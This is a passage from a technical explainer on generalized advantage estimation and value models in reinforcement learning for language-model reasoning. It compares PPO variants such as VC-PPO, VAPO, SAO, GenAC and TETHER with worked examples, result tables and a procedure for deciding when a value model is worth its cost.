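The second equality holds because all the values except the first and last cancel. A larger $k$ uses more of the sampled trajectory, so the estimate depends less on the value model and more on chance.

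*Generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE, avoids choosing a single $k$ by averaging all these estimates with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, which sum to 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed the method, though they credit the formula to earlier work. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ occurs in every estimate with $k > l$, so its total weight is

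$$\gamma^l\,(1-\lambda)\,(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = (\gamma\lambda)^l$$

and the whole average reduces to

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The sum stops at the end of the episode. Code computes it backwards from the last step, using $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$.

At λ = 0 only $\delta_t$ remains. At λ = 1 with $\gamma = 1$ and a terminal reward, the errors telescope to $R - V(s_t)$. For any λ, collecting the terms gives

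$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-1-t}\,R \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-1-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; V(s_t)$$

The weights on the result and on the later predictions sum to 1, and λ sets how much goes to each. The result's share shrinks with every step between the action and the end.

### The coat problem at three values of λ

The temporal-difference errors in the failed attempt were +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2.

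| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20% off 150 leaves 120 | +0.3 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 2. A further 10% is 15 | −0.6 | −0.79 | −0.8 |
| 3. 120 − 15 = 105 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At λ = 1 the mistake gets the largest penalty, but only because the value before it was high. If the model had taken the correct second step and then failed at the third, that correct step would also have received −0.8. The good first step receives −0.5, as it does with a group baseline. So within one episode, λ = 1 does not single out the mistake, and the value model only reduces noise.

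The average over many episodes does single out the mistake. One in five attempts with the mistake recovers, so the mistake receives +0.2 in those attempts and −0.8 in the rest. The mean is −0.6, which is its true credit, compared with −0.3 under uniform credit.

At λ = 0 the weights equal the true credits in this single episode, because the values in the example are exact. If the value model wrongly predicts 0.4 after the first step, that good step gets a weight of −0.1 at λ = 0, and training discourages it. At λ = 0.95 the same error changes the first step's weight only from −0.45 to −0.47, and at λ = 1 the error doesn't affect the weight.

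With exact values, the average weight on the first step is +0.3 for any λ, because the later temporal-difference errors average to zero and add only noise. The variance of the weight rises from 0 at λ = 0 to 0.138 at λ = 0.95 and 0.16 at λ = 1. When the values are inexact, the later errors do not average to zero, and including them partly corrects the first error.

The discount factor γ changes the credit being estimated, while λ changes only how it is estimated. Lowering γ to 0.9 changes the first step's true credit to 0.243, and even a perfect value model would not undo this, because it would predict the discounted values. Schulman and colleagues note that γ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted gradient however accurate the value model is, while λ below 1 does so only when the model is inaccurate. In their experiments with simulated robots, the best λ was much lower than the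 best γ.

The example also understates how much a λ of 0.95 usually weakens the final result's effect on early steps. With three steps, the first still receives 90% of the final result. If the same solution had 300 tokens and λ applied to each token, the first token would receive about 0.00002%.

### Why PPO's answers became shorter

Yuan, Yue and colleagues found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) that standard PPO failed on problems that need long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used λ = 0.95 for everything and initialized the value model from a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. Early in training, answers became much shorter and accuracy on AIME, a competition exam, fell.

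The checking program did not score short answers higher, so they looked for the cause in the advantages and found that earlier tokens had higher advantages. They traced this to the reward model, which had been trained to score text only at the final token and tended to give unfinished answers lower scores. Used as a value model, it therefore predicted higher values as any answer progressed. Suppose it predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 before the three steps of the coat problem. At λ = 0 the weights are +0.2, +0.2 and −0.6, so training reinforces the mistake along with the good step because both made the answer more complete.

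The second cause was the decay of the final reward. PPO commonly trains the value model on $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, in which the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{T-1-t}$. At λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens from the end, that weight is about 0.6%, so the model learns almost entirely from its own later predictions, which were initially wrong. Repeated updates can carry the final reward's influence further back, but each update carries it only about 20 tokens, and the policy keeps changing meanwhile.

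Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. First, it pretrains the value model with λ = 1 on attempts from the fixed starting policy. Second, during joint training, it uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages, which they call decoupled GAE. They argue that noise in the targets matters less for the value model because regression averages it out.

After pretraining, answers no longer collapsed. Yuan and colleagues report an improvement on AIME from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the two figures come from runs with different token limits. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.9%. The 49.0% comes from training with a limit of 16,000, for which the results table lists 48.8% for VC-PPO and 38.9% for GRPO. At that limit, VC-PPO and GRPO were nearly equal on science questions and programming contests.

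The next table shows the tests with the 8,000-token limit. The last column gives the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Method | Policy's λ | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME, 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | – | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 |

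Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% for VC-PPO without decoupled GAE. Three of the four scores in that row are identical to those for a policy λ of 1, which suggests that both sets of scores come from the same run, with λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the row supports lowering the policy's λ, and the experiment does not measure how much λ = 0.95 harms the value model's targets.

Accuracy also depended on the amount of pretraining. After 100 steps of policy training, it was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting in the 150-step run. The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, which they interpret as the model finding the right range and then learning which tokens help. If so, a warm-up that ends with the fast phase would miss most of the information about individual steps. They also report that accuracy fell markedly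 without pretraining, but give no figures for that run.

### VAPO

A month later, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported figures for a similar test. The method keeps both of VC-PPO's changes and adds five more.

One addition makes the policy's λ depend on the length $l$ of the attempt:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The total weight on the temporal-difference errors, $1/(1-\lambda)$, is then $\alpha l$, a fixed fraction of the text's length. With their $\alpha$ of 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.95 at 400 tokens, 0.98 at 1,000 and 0.998 at 10,000. Very short texts need a lower limit on $\lambda$, since the formula gives 0 at 20 tokens and a negative number below that.

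VAPO also averages the policy loss over all tokens in the batch, so that a token in a long attempt counts as much as one in a short attempt. The other three additions make better use of rare successes. VAPO allows larger increases than decreases in a token's probability before clipping, adds a small loss for imitating correct answers, and samples 512 prompts 16 times each instead of 8,192 prompts once each.

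VAPO reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 within 5,000 gradient steps of training Qwen2.5 32B, and three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61%. Standard PPO reached 5%, and the published result for DAPO, which has no value model, was 50%. The table shows VAPO's accuracy after removing one change at a time.

| Removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for value model and policy | 33 |
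| λ that depends on length | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Averaging over tokens | 53 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several attempts per prompt | 55 |

The seven losses add up to 123 points, over twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend heavily on each other. Without pretraining, the answers collapsed as they had in standard PPO. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to 33% to reward decay, and this drop is better evidence of the harm from reward decay than VC-PPO's.

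Their explanation of the length-dependent λ is less convincing. They object to λ = 0.95 because almost none of the result reaches a token 100 positions from the end. But with $\alpha = 0.05$, the weight of the result at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two billionths, whatever the text's length. The weight exceeds 10% only in about the last eighth of the text. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the change does extend the stretch of predictions averaged into each token's advantage from about 20 tokens to about 500. The 15-point improvement more likely comes from this longer averaging than from restoring the result to early tokens.

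### Keeping up with the policy

As the policy changes during training, the value model has to be updated to match it. SAO, a method from Hou and colleagues, depends on its value model more than most methods do because it samples one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes, which leaves no group mean to use as a baseline. SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

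SAO updates the value model twice for each policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate. Hou and colleagues found that the value model's gradients were much larger than the policy's and that the instability came mainly from the attention layers, so they freeze those layers and train the rest. Performance fell when they updated the value model only once per batch or trained all its parameters. They also found it essential to pretrain the value model on much more data, but they did not publish the model or the data.

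For agents, SAO computes GAE only over tokens that the model wrote. It skips each tool response, connecting the last token of one output directly to the first token of the next. This avoids unreliable value predictions in the middle of a tool's response. It also keeps λ from shrinking later errors across long responses. At 0.999 per token, a 2,000-token response would otherwise reduce all later errors to 14% of their size. Hou and colleagues overstate the benefit when they say that skipping filters out the randomness of the environment, because the value at the start of the next output still reflects whatever the tool returned.

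In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SAO with Qwen3-4B but left out the large pretraining stage. They started the value model from the policy's weights and trained it for only ten steps before the policy began to learn. At that point its explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python tool, far worse than predicting a constant. It reached 0 at about steps 30 and 36, respectively. At step 100, this version of SAO was 9.9 points behind GRPO without the tool and 6.0 points behind with it.

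With the tool, explained variance rose from 0.1 at step 50 to 0.4 at step 200, and by step 500 the method was 1.4 points ahead. But on mathematics without the tool, it fell behind GRPO after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Negative explained variance is therefore a reason to delay training the policy with the value model, but credit assignment isn't guaranteed to be useful once explained variance turns positive. Bai and colleagues propose training the policy with group baselines until the value model passes tests of explained variance and of how well it ranks answers to the same prompt.

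### Does a lower λ bias the update?

Yuan and colleagues claim that GAE can use any value function, at any λ, without biasing the policy gradient. Their proof writes the advantage as a mixture of $k$-step returns minus $V(s_t)$, then drops $V(s_t)$ because it is a baseline. Dropping it is valid, but the $k$-step returns still contain later predictions such as $V(s_{t+1})$ and $V(s_{t+2})$. These depend on the action at step $t$, so errors in them don't cancel out of the gradient.

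The earlier choice between a good and a poor first step is a counterexample. At λ = 0, predicting 0.1 instead of 0.8 after the good step changed the average update from the true gradient of 0.15 to −0.025. With the same error and correct predictions elsewhere, the average update is 0.141 at λ = 0.95 and 0.15 at λ = 1. Schulman and colleagues prove that, in general, the advantage estimate with its baseline removed must be an unbiased estimate of the action value. For an arbitrary value function, only λ = 1 ensures this.

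Training the value model with λ = 1 and the policy with λ = 0.95 adds no bias beyond that from the value model's own errors, and using λ = 1 for the value model probably reduces those errors.

Venkatraman and colleagues argue the opposite, that a lower λ biases training and should generally be avoided unless the value function fits perfectly. They used λ = 1 in their main experiments. However, in a side experiment on reasoning puzzles with two runs per setting, a policy λ of 0.999888 earned clearly higher rewards than λ = 1. They chose 0.999888 so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer would still receive 40% of the final reward.

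Their theory is right, but the advice to avoid lower values is too strong. A little bias can be worth accepting if it removes enough noise, as VC-PPO's results at 0.95 and 0.99 also suggest. The table compares how much of the final result reaches the first token under each of these choices.

| Choice of λ for the policy | Weight in a text of 1,000 tokens | Weight in a text of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
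| 0.95 (VC-PPO) | below $10^{-22}$ | 0 |
| Length-dependent, α = 0.05 (VAPO) | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Length-dependent, α = 1.5 (SAO) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.999888 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two choices rely almost completely on the value model for early tokens, which may explain why both methods depend heavily on pretraining. A new value model calls for more caution, so a sensible order is to train it with λ = 1 throughout, start the policy at λ = 1 too, and then try a policy λ at which about half of the final result still reaches the first token. A search over 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would include no such value.

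### λ and the length of answers

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that λ affects how long answers become. They consider PPO with the loss averaged over the $T$ tokens of each answer. The last temporal-difference error is $\delta_{T-1} = r - V(s_{T-1})$, where $r$ is the final reward. GAE passes it back to earlier tokens with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, which add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$ in a long answer. Its contribution to the average loss is therefore about

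$$-\frac{r - V(s_{T-1})}{T\,(1-\lambda)}$$

When the reward is negative, this loss is positive and shrinks as the answer gets longer. With λ = 0.95, a reward of −0.5 and a predicted value near 0, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. When the reward is positive, the loss is negative and largest in magnitude for short answers. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that training pushes the model towards long answers when it fails and short ones when it succeeds. At λ = 1, the length cancels out of this term.

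In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO on four problems it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. Its answers grew longer as the loss fell. Since no answer earned more than any other, the growth must have come from the training process.

The theory explains the growth in length less well. A smaller loss on long answers doesn't by itself make the policy favour them, because the gradient depends on each token's advantage, not on how losses compare across answers. Averaging the loss over each answer's own length also matters. The same division favours long failures in GRPO, and VAPO removes it by averaging over the batch. If the value model correctly predicted −0.5 everywhere, every temporal-difference error would be 0, and λ would have no effect on length.

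Errors in the value model can affect response length more directly. Fatemi and colleagues report that their value model tends to overestimate when rewards are negative and underestimate when they are positive. If every prediction is too high by the same amount, the errors cancel between successive tokens except at the last one, which has no later prediction to offset its error. When λ is below 1, the resulting penalty falls mainly on the ending, so the policy learns to put off finishing. Predictions that are too low have the opposite effect. When λ = 1, all tokens carry the same offset, which acts as a baseline.

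How λ affects answer length depends on how the value model is wrong, which also explains the different result in VC-PPO's experiments. There, PPO at λ = 0.95 made answers shorter on hard problems with a reward of −1 for failure. The value model in those experiments had a different error, in that its predictions rose as the text became more complete.

Fatemi and colleagues add that λ = 1 makes the average loss more sensitive to value errors as answers get longer. Their bound on this effect grows in proportion to $T$, but it assumes that all the errors could have the same sign. At λ = 1 the average advantage is $r$ minus the average predicted value, so the effect can't exceed the range of the predictions, however long the answer is.

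"Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning" recommends λ below 1 over discounting for shortening answers, on the grounds that a discount factor weakens the effect of distant rewards on early steps. After further PPO training on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve, average answers on MATH-500 shrank from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 3,718 to 2,041 for a 7-billion one. Accuracy fell by 3.2 and 2.6 points, respectively. But training on occasionally solvable problems with GRPO, which has no λ, also shortened answers. Discounting the reward for successes lets the trainer specify how much accuracy to give up for brevity. Lowering λ shortens answers only through the value model's errors, so the effect should fade as the value model improves.

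## Deciding whether a value model earns its cost

VC-PPO and VAPO showed that a carefully trained value model can improve results on long reasoning problems. But the model takes up memory and computation that a trainer could use for more attempts, so it has to remove enough noise to justify that use.

### The price and the possible saving

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, count the arithmetic operations that each method needs. For a network with $P$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens, generating the text takes about $2PT$ operations, reading it takes $2PT$ and training on it takes $6PT$. A method with a group baseline does each of these once, for a total of $10PT$. A value model of the same size also has to read the text and train on it, which adds $8PT$, so each round of training takes 1.8 times as many operations.

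The coat problem suggests how much a value model could help. With λ = 1, the weight on a step is the result minus the baseline, and the noise in the update grows roughly in proportion to the mean square of that weight. RLOO's baseline is also noisy, because it comes from only $K-1$ other attempts. For a success rate of $p$, its variance is $p(1-p)/(K-1)$, which is 0.036 here with eight attempts. The table covers attempts that begin with the good first step.

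| Step | Mean squared weight with RLOO, eight attempts | Mean squared weight with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.07 |

Exact values reduce the total from 0.86 to 0.48, about the same reduction as running 1.8 times as many attempts. In this example, a perfect value model would only break even with running more attempts, and a real one would do worse. Setting λ below 1 could remove more noise but might add bias.

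The count of operations leaves out tool calls and waiting, which can account for most of the time spent training agents. Suppose one attempt in 20 takes ten times as long as the rest. A group of eight then has a 34% chance of containing at least one slow attempt, and the others can't contribute until it finishes. Asynchronous training keeps the processors busy by updating the policy while attempts are still running, but the finished attempts then come from an increasingly outdated policy. Hou and colleagues give this as a reason for making only one attempt per prompt. Sometimes only one attempt is possible, for example when an agent is working with a live user who won't repeat the conversation.

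The group size $K$ also matters. Noise in RLOO's baseline increases the variance of the weight by a fraction $1/(K-1)$, which is 100% with two attempts, 14% with eight and 7% with sixteen. In large groups, a better estimate of the starting value therefore helps very little, and a value model is worth using only if it tracks how the value changes during the attempt.

### Recoverable mistakes

The report on Kimi k1.5 (2025), a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, argues against value models for a different reason. A value model penalizes a wrong step even if the policy would have recovered from it, which could discourage the trial and error that long reasoning needs. For example, an attempt at the coat problem might make the 10% mistake, then notice it and reach 108 euros.

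| Step | Group baseline | Exact values, λ = 1 | Exact values, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| The correction | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

A value model gives the correction more credit than the group baseline does and the mistake less, and at λ = 0 it penalizes the mistake. Averaged over many attempts, though, the update is the same in all three columns, so the group baseline also makes the mistake less likely in the long run.

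Kimi's argument therefore needs a further assumption, such as that practice at recovering from mistakes on easy problems later helps on hard ones. The policy gradient does not account for that benefit under either baseline, although the noise of uniform credit may happen to preserve some detours. The argument is stronger against an inaccurate value model. If the model underestimates the policy's ability to recover and λ is below 1, training will penalize detours too heavily.

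### What laboratories chose

DeepSeek-R1's developers used GRPO. According to Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), they reasoned that the value of an unfinished path might be hard to learn because so many paths are possible. He adds that a model writing code may have a wrong idea, then go back and change it. Venkatraman and colleagues report that their own value models did best in a narrow range of λ just below 1. They say DeepSeek's comparison with PPO missed this range because it included only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1.

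The developers of GLM-5.2 chose SAO, which uses a value model. DAPO and VAPO appeared within weeks of each other in 2025 and share several authors, but only VAPO uses a value model, so even one group of researchers may not have a settled preference.

Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the same clipping rule for both. SAO was 3.8 to 4.3 points ahead on four mathematics tests with a Python tool, and solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 27.0% for GRPO. The methods differed in more than the value model, since each batch of 128 attempts covered 128 prompts under SAO but only 16 under GRPO. A fairer comparison replaced the value model with the mean of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. This baseline did reasonably well but remained far behind SAO. But SAO's value model had extensive pretraining, and Bai and colleagues found that SAO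 fell behind GRPO on mathematics without that pretraining.

Training can avoid waiting for slow attempts without a value model. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes asynchronous training that uses one attempt per prompt and no value model, and that limits how much long failures can dominate the update. The paper claims this is the first method of its kind to scale to long training runs and large models. *SPO++* (2026) builds on a method that records how the policy did on earlier visits to the same prompt. It also mentions $V_0$, a frozen model that predicts the chance of success from the prompt alone. All of these can replace the group mean, but they give every step of an attempt the same baseline.

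In a December 2025 interview, John Schulman, first author of the 2015 paper on GAE, discussed why value functions were unpopular. He thought they helped little at the time but might come back into use. daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions* summarizes the interview.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, was more optimistic in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He pointed out that a learner without a value function learns nothing from a long task until it has proposed a solution. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. With a value function, a model that concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is unpromising could likewise learn immediately not to choose it in similar situations. When Patel raised DeepSeek's objection, Sutskever replied that the objection showed a "lack of faith in deep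 learning". But he also said that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, only more slowly.

Learning before the result is known requires bootstrapping. The main experiments with new value models described below all use λ = 1 for the policy, so the policy learns only after the result is known, and the value model serves only to reduce noise. These experiments therefore can't show whether Sutskever is right about the larger benefit.

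### A value model that reasons before it scores

An ordinary value model produces its prediction in a single pass through the network, which Shan and colleagues think is part of why it predicts badly. In their method, GenAC, the value model first reasons in writing about the partial solution, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly.

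They first trained the value model to imitate assessments written by GPT-5. Then they froze the policy and used reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$ for a prediction $\hat v$ and a result $R$. If the true value is $v$, the expected reward is

$$1 - v(1-v) - (v-\hat v)^2$$

The value model therefore does best by predicting whichever of the 11 possible scores is closest to the true value. The imitation stage mainly kept the model's reasoning at a stable length. Without that stage, the mean squared error after reinforcement learning was 0.056 instead of 0.051.

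Both kinds of value model were trained to predict the success rate of a fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. The value models ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and each size had ten training runs with different random seeds. The correct values came from 16 continuations sampled from each of 14,190 points in attempts at 1,024 problems. The ordinary value models had almost the same average error at every size, and their error varied sharply between seeds. GenAC's error was lower at every size, fell as the model grew and varied much less between seeds.

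Some of the measured error comes from estimating the success rate from 16 continuations. That estimate has a variance of up to 0.016, so even a perfect value model would not score 0. On problems like those in training, the error was 0.067 for the ordinary model and 0.053 for GenAC. On AIME 2024, it was 0.052 for the ordinary model and 0.025 for GenAC.

A ranking test is more informative because credit assignment depends on comparing possible next steps. Shan and colleagues gave each value model several candidate segments and checked how often the segment it ranked highest was the best one, according to 32 continuations from each segment.

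| Number of candidates | Random choice | Ordinary value model | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

With two candidates, the ordinary model scores only about ten points above chance. Near-ties and noise in the continuations lower the achievable score, but the result still suggests that the model is poor at identifying the better step. General ability isn't enough either. GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 with the information about the policy and 0.164 without it, while GenAC's trained 8-billion-parameter model had errors of 0.051 and 0.058, respectively.

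They then trained the policy for 200 steps with each method and tested it on six sets of math problems. The compute figures in the table include value pretraining.

| Method | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Range between runs (%) | Total computation relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 49.96 | 49.50–50.22 | 1 |
| VC-PPO | 3 | 50.85 | 50.39–51.23 | 2.1 |
| GenAC | 1 | 51.90 | – | 4.5 |

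Shan and colleagues describe GenAC as clearly better than both, but the evidence is weak. GenAC had only one run, and its lead of 1.05 points over VC-PPO's mean is not much larger than the gap between VC-PPO's best and worst runs. The whole lead comes from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four tests, GenAC was an average of 0.2 points behind VC-PPO.

All methods in the comparison used the same number of attempts, but not the same amount of computation. GRPO might have done better with 4.5 times as much computation, though its accuracy had begun to level off. GenAC could use less computation if it evaluated fewer points in each attempt. Shan and colleagues calculate that reducing the number from 33 to 5 would cut the computation for a training round from 3.8 to 2.1 times that of GRPO, but they didn't test how this would affect accuracy.

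### Does complexity explain the plateau?

The theoretical case for GenAC comes from computational complexity. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. TC⁰ is the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. A single pass through a transformer falls within TC⁰ because the network has a fixed number of layers. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P. If they are right, some problems in P need more consecutive steps than a single pass provides.

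Feng and Zhong (2024) constructed decision problems in which computing the optimal value is as hard as any problem in P. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, no single-pass model can compute these values for inputs of every length. A transformer can compute them if it is allowed to write out enough intermediate steps. Shan and colleagues infer from this that enlarging an ordinary value model should help little, and their measurements agree.

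The argument is consistent with the plateau but doesn't explain it. The theorem concerns exact optimal values in specially constructed problems, whereas a value model only has to approximate the success rate of one policy. Nobody has shown that success rates on mathematics problems are among the hard cases. The theorem also describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a model with 14 billion parameters will do no better than one with 0.6 billion on texts of a few thousand tokens.

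The variation between seeds is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Two runs of the same network can represent the same functions, so if one ends with a much larger error, the cause must be the training. Shan and colleagues do say that limited expressiveness is only part of the difficulty. They also acknowledge that the theory requires reasoning that lengthens with the input, while their value model could write at most 1,024 tokens. Training GenAC with several limits on reasoning length would test the theory more directly.

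### Predicting a distribution

A single-pass value model can also improve if only its output layer and training loss change. *Start Classifying* (2026) divides the range of possible values into 101 bins with centres $z_i$. The value model gives each bin a probability $p_i$, and PPO uses the average

$$\hat V = \sum_i p_i\,z_i$$

In the best version, the training target spreads probability over the bins around the observed return, following a normal distribution. The value model minimizes cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, instead of squared error, and the policy update stays the same.

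The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of competition problems. All the methods except DAPO use PPO and differ only in how they train the value model.

| Value model | Mean accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 16.0 | 42.3 |
| Squared error | 15.9 | 38.5 |
| Two classes, success and failure | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| 101 bins, target in one bin | 14.9 | 43.6 |
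| 101 bins, target split between two bins | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| 101 bins, smoothed target | 18.7 | 48.1 |

Adding outputs does not help by itself, because the version with its target in one bin had the lowest mean accuracy. The smoothed version also did better than the squared-error version when tested with a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base (17.2% against 15.3%), and on questions that require a search engine (47.1% against 44.9%).

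The smoothed version reduced the error in predicted success rates by 19% at points in AIME 2024 solutions, measured against 256 continuations from each point. Most of the improvement was at points where the policy would probably fail. This is some evidence that training, as well as the limits of a single pass, makes ordinary value models less accurate.

The paper links the higher accuracy to more balanced advantages. With squared error, the average advantage on AIME 2024 was −0.60 in failed attempts and +0.23 in successful ones, while the smoothed version gave about −0.46 and +0.46. At λ = 1, these figures imply that the squared-error model predicted, on average, 0.60 in failures and 0.77 in successes, and the smoothed model about 0.46 and 0.54. The smoothed model is less overconfident, but its average predictions for successes and failures are closer together.

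At λ = 1, though, a prediction that is always too high is just a poor baseline. Balance alone therefore can't explain the higher accuracy, and the paper says it has not shown that balance is the only cause.

### Letting the value model see the answer

Venkatraman and colleagues make prediction easier by giving the value model information that the policy doesn't have. At λ = 1, this is safe if the information meets their condition for baselines. The condition allows a reference answer, the other attempts at the same prompt and the rewards for those attempts, but not later tokens or tool responses from the attempt being evaluated.

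The value model must not receive the attempt's own verdict as input, because it would then predict $R$ perfectly. The weight $R - V$ would be 0 for every token, and the policy would learn nothing.

Although a reference answer in principle adds no information beyond the problem itself, giving it to the value model lets the model estimate whether a partial solution is heading toward the correct answer without having to solve the problem. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter policy, comparing methods by their average reward at the end of training.

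| Task | Attempts per prompt | Extra information | Ordinary value model against group mean | Value model with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 1 | Answer | No group mean available | Better than the ordinary one |
| Reasoning puzzles | 8 | Answer | Better | Best of the three |
| Predicting program inputs and outputs | 4 | The other three attempts and their rewards | Slightly worse | Best of the three |
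| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | Worse | Best of the three |

The extra information helped most in Sudoku, where an ordinary value model has to work out most of the solution to determine whether a half-filled grid is still correct. This supports the idea that some values are hard to compute, but it does not show that a model limited to a single pass cannot learn them.

The puzzle results average only two runs, and the others average three. In each comparison, training with the group mean used two to four eight-GPU machines, and training with a value model used two more. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the computation, so the results are stronger evidence that extra information improves a value model than that a value model is worth the extra computation.

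### Mixing the two baselines

Venkatraman and colleagues gave their value models only 20 updates before policy training began. A value model with so little preparation can harm the early updates, so they also tested TETHER, which mixes its prediction with RLOO's baseline. For token $t$ of attempt $i$, the mixture is

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,V(s_{i,t})$$

Here $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is the mean reward of the other attempts. The policy's weight is $R_i - b_{i,t}$. At $\rho = 0$ this is RLOO, and at $\rho = 1$ it is the value model with λ = 1.

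Training starts at $\rho = 0$. After each batch, the algorithm finds the mixture that would have predicted the results with the smallest squared error. Writing $B$ for the group baseline, that is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-B)(V-B)]}{\mathbb{E}[(V-B)^2]}$$

The next batch uses 95% of the old $\rho$ plus 5% of this estimate. The delay is necessary because fitting $\rho$ to a batch and applying it to the same batch would let an attempt's own result influence its baseline.

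Suppose the true value after the first step of the coat problem is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and the group baseline is 0.5. The value model's predictions are right on average but have an independent error of typical size 0.3. Then $\hat\rho = 0.09/(0.09+0.09) = 0.5$. The mean squared distance from the true value is 0.09 for either the group mean or the value model alone, but 0.045 for the mixture, because their errors partly cancel. So even a value model no more accurate than the group mean can be useful.

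TETHER earned higher rewards than the value model alone on all four tasks. It did better than the group mean on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, about the same on program prediction and worse on Sudoku. Training on Sudoku also ended with the largest $\rho$, although the value model alone did badly there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that bad predictions early in training held the policy back long after the value model had improved. If so, a value model that predicts well at the end of training may still have harmed the policy earlier.

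### A procedure for choosing

The break-even calculation for the coat problem can serve as a general test. Let $B$ be the baseline that the trainer would use without a value model, $C$ the full cost of an attempt, including training on it, tool calls and waiting, and $C_V$ the extra cost of the value model. At λ = 1, the value model is likely to be worthwhile if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-B)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(R-V)^2]} > \frac{C+C_V}{C}$$

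The left side estimates how many times more attempts would be needed to reduce noise by the same amount without a value model. It is only a rough guide because it treats all tokens as equally important. With the operation counts from Shan and colleagues, the right side is 1.8 when attempts require only computation. If tools and waiting make each attempt four times as expensive, the right side falls to 1.2, and the value model only has to reduce the mean squared weight by 17%.

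1. For answers of up to a few thousand tokens that are cheap to generate and check, use groups of about eight and no value model. The evidence that a value model repays its cost here is weak.
2. If the main problem is waiting for slow attempts, or if only one attempt per prompt is possible, first try a baseline from earlier rewards on the same prompt. This is much cheaper than a value model, but it works only if prompts recur.
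3. If attempts are long or expensive, or groups have fewer than four attempts, freeze the policy and train a value model on its attempts. Measure both sides of the inequality on prompts that the value model has not seen. Also check with continuations whether it ranks possible next steps clearly better than chance.
4. If it fails, try more pretraining, a smoothed classification target, or a reference answer as extra input. Keep λ = 1 while testing these changes.
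5. If it passes and groups are available, start with the group baseline and mix in the value model as TETHER does. Without groups, wait until the value model passes before training the policy with it. Repeat the measurement during training.
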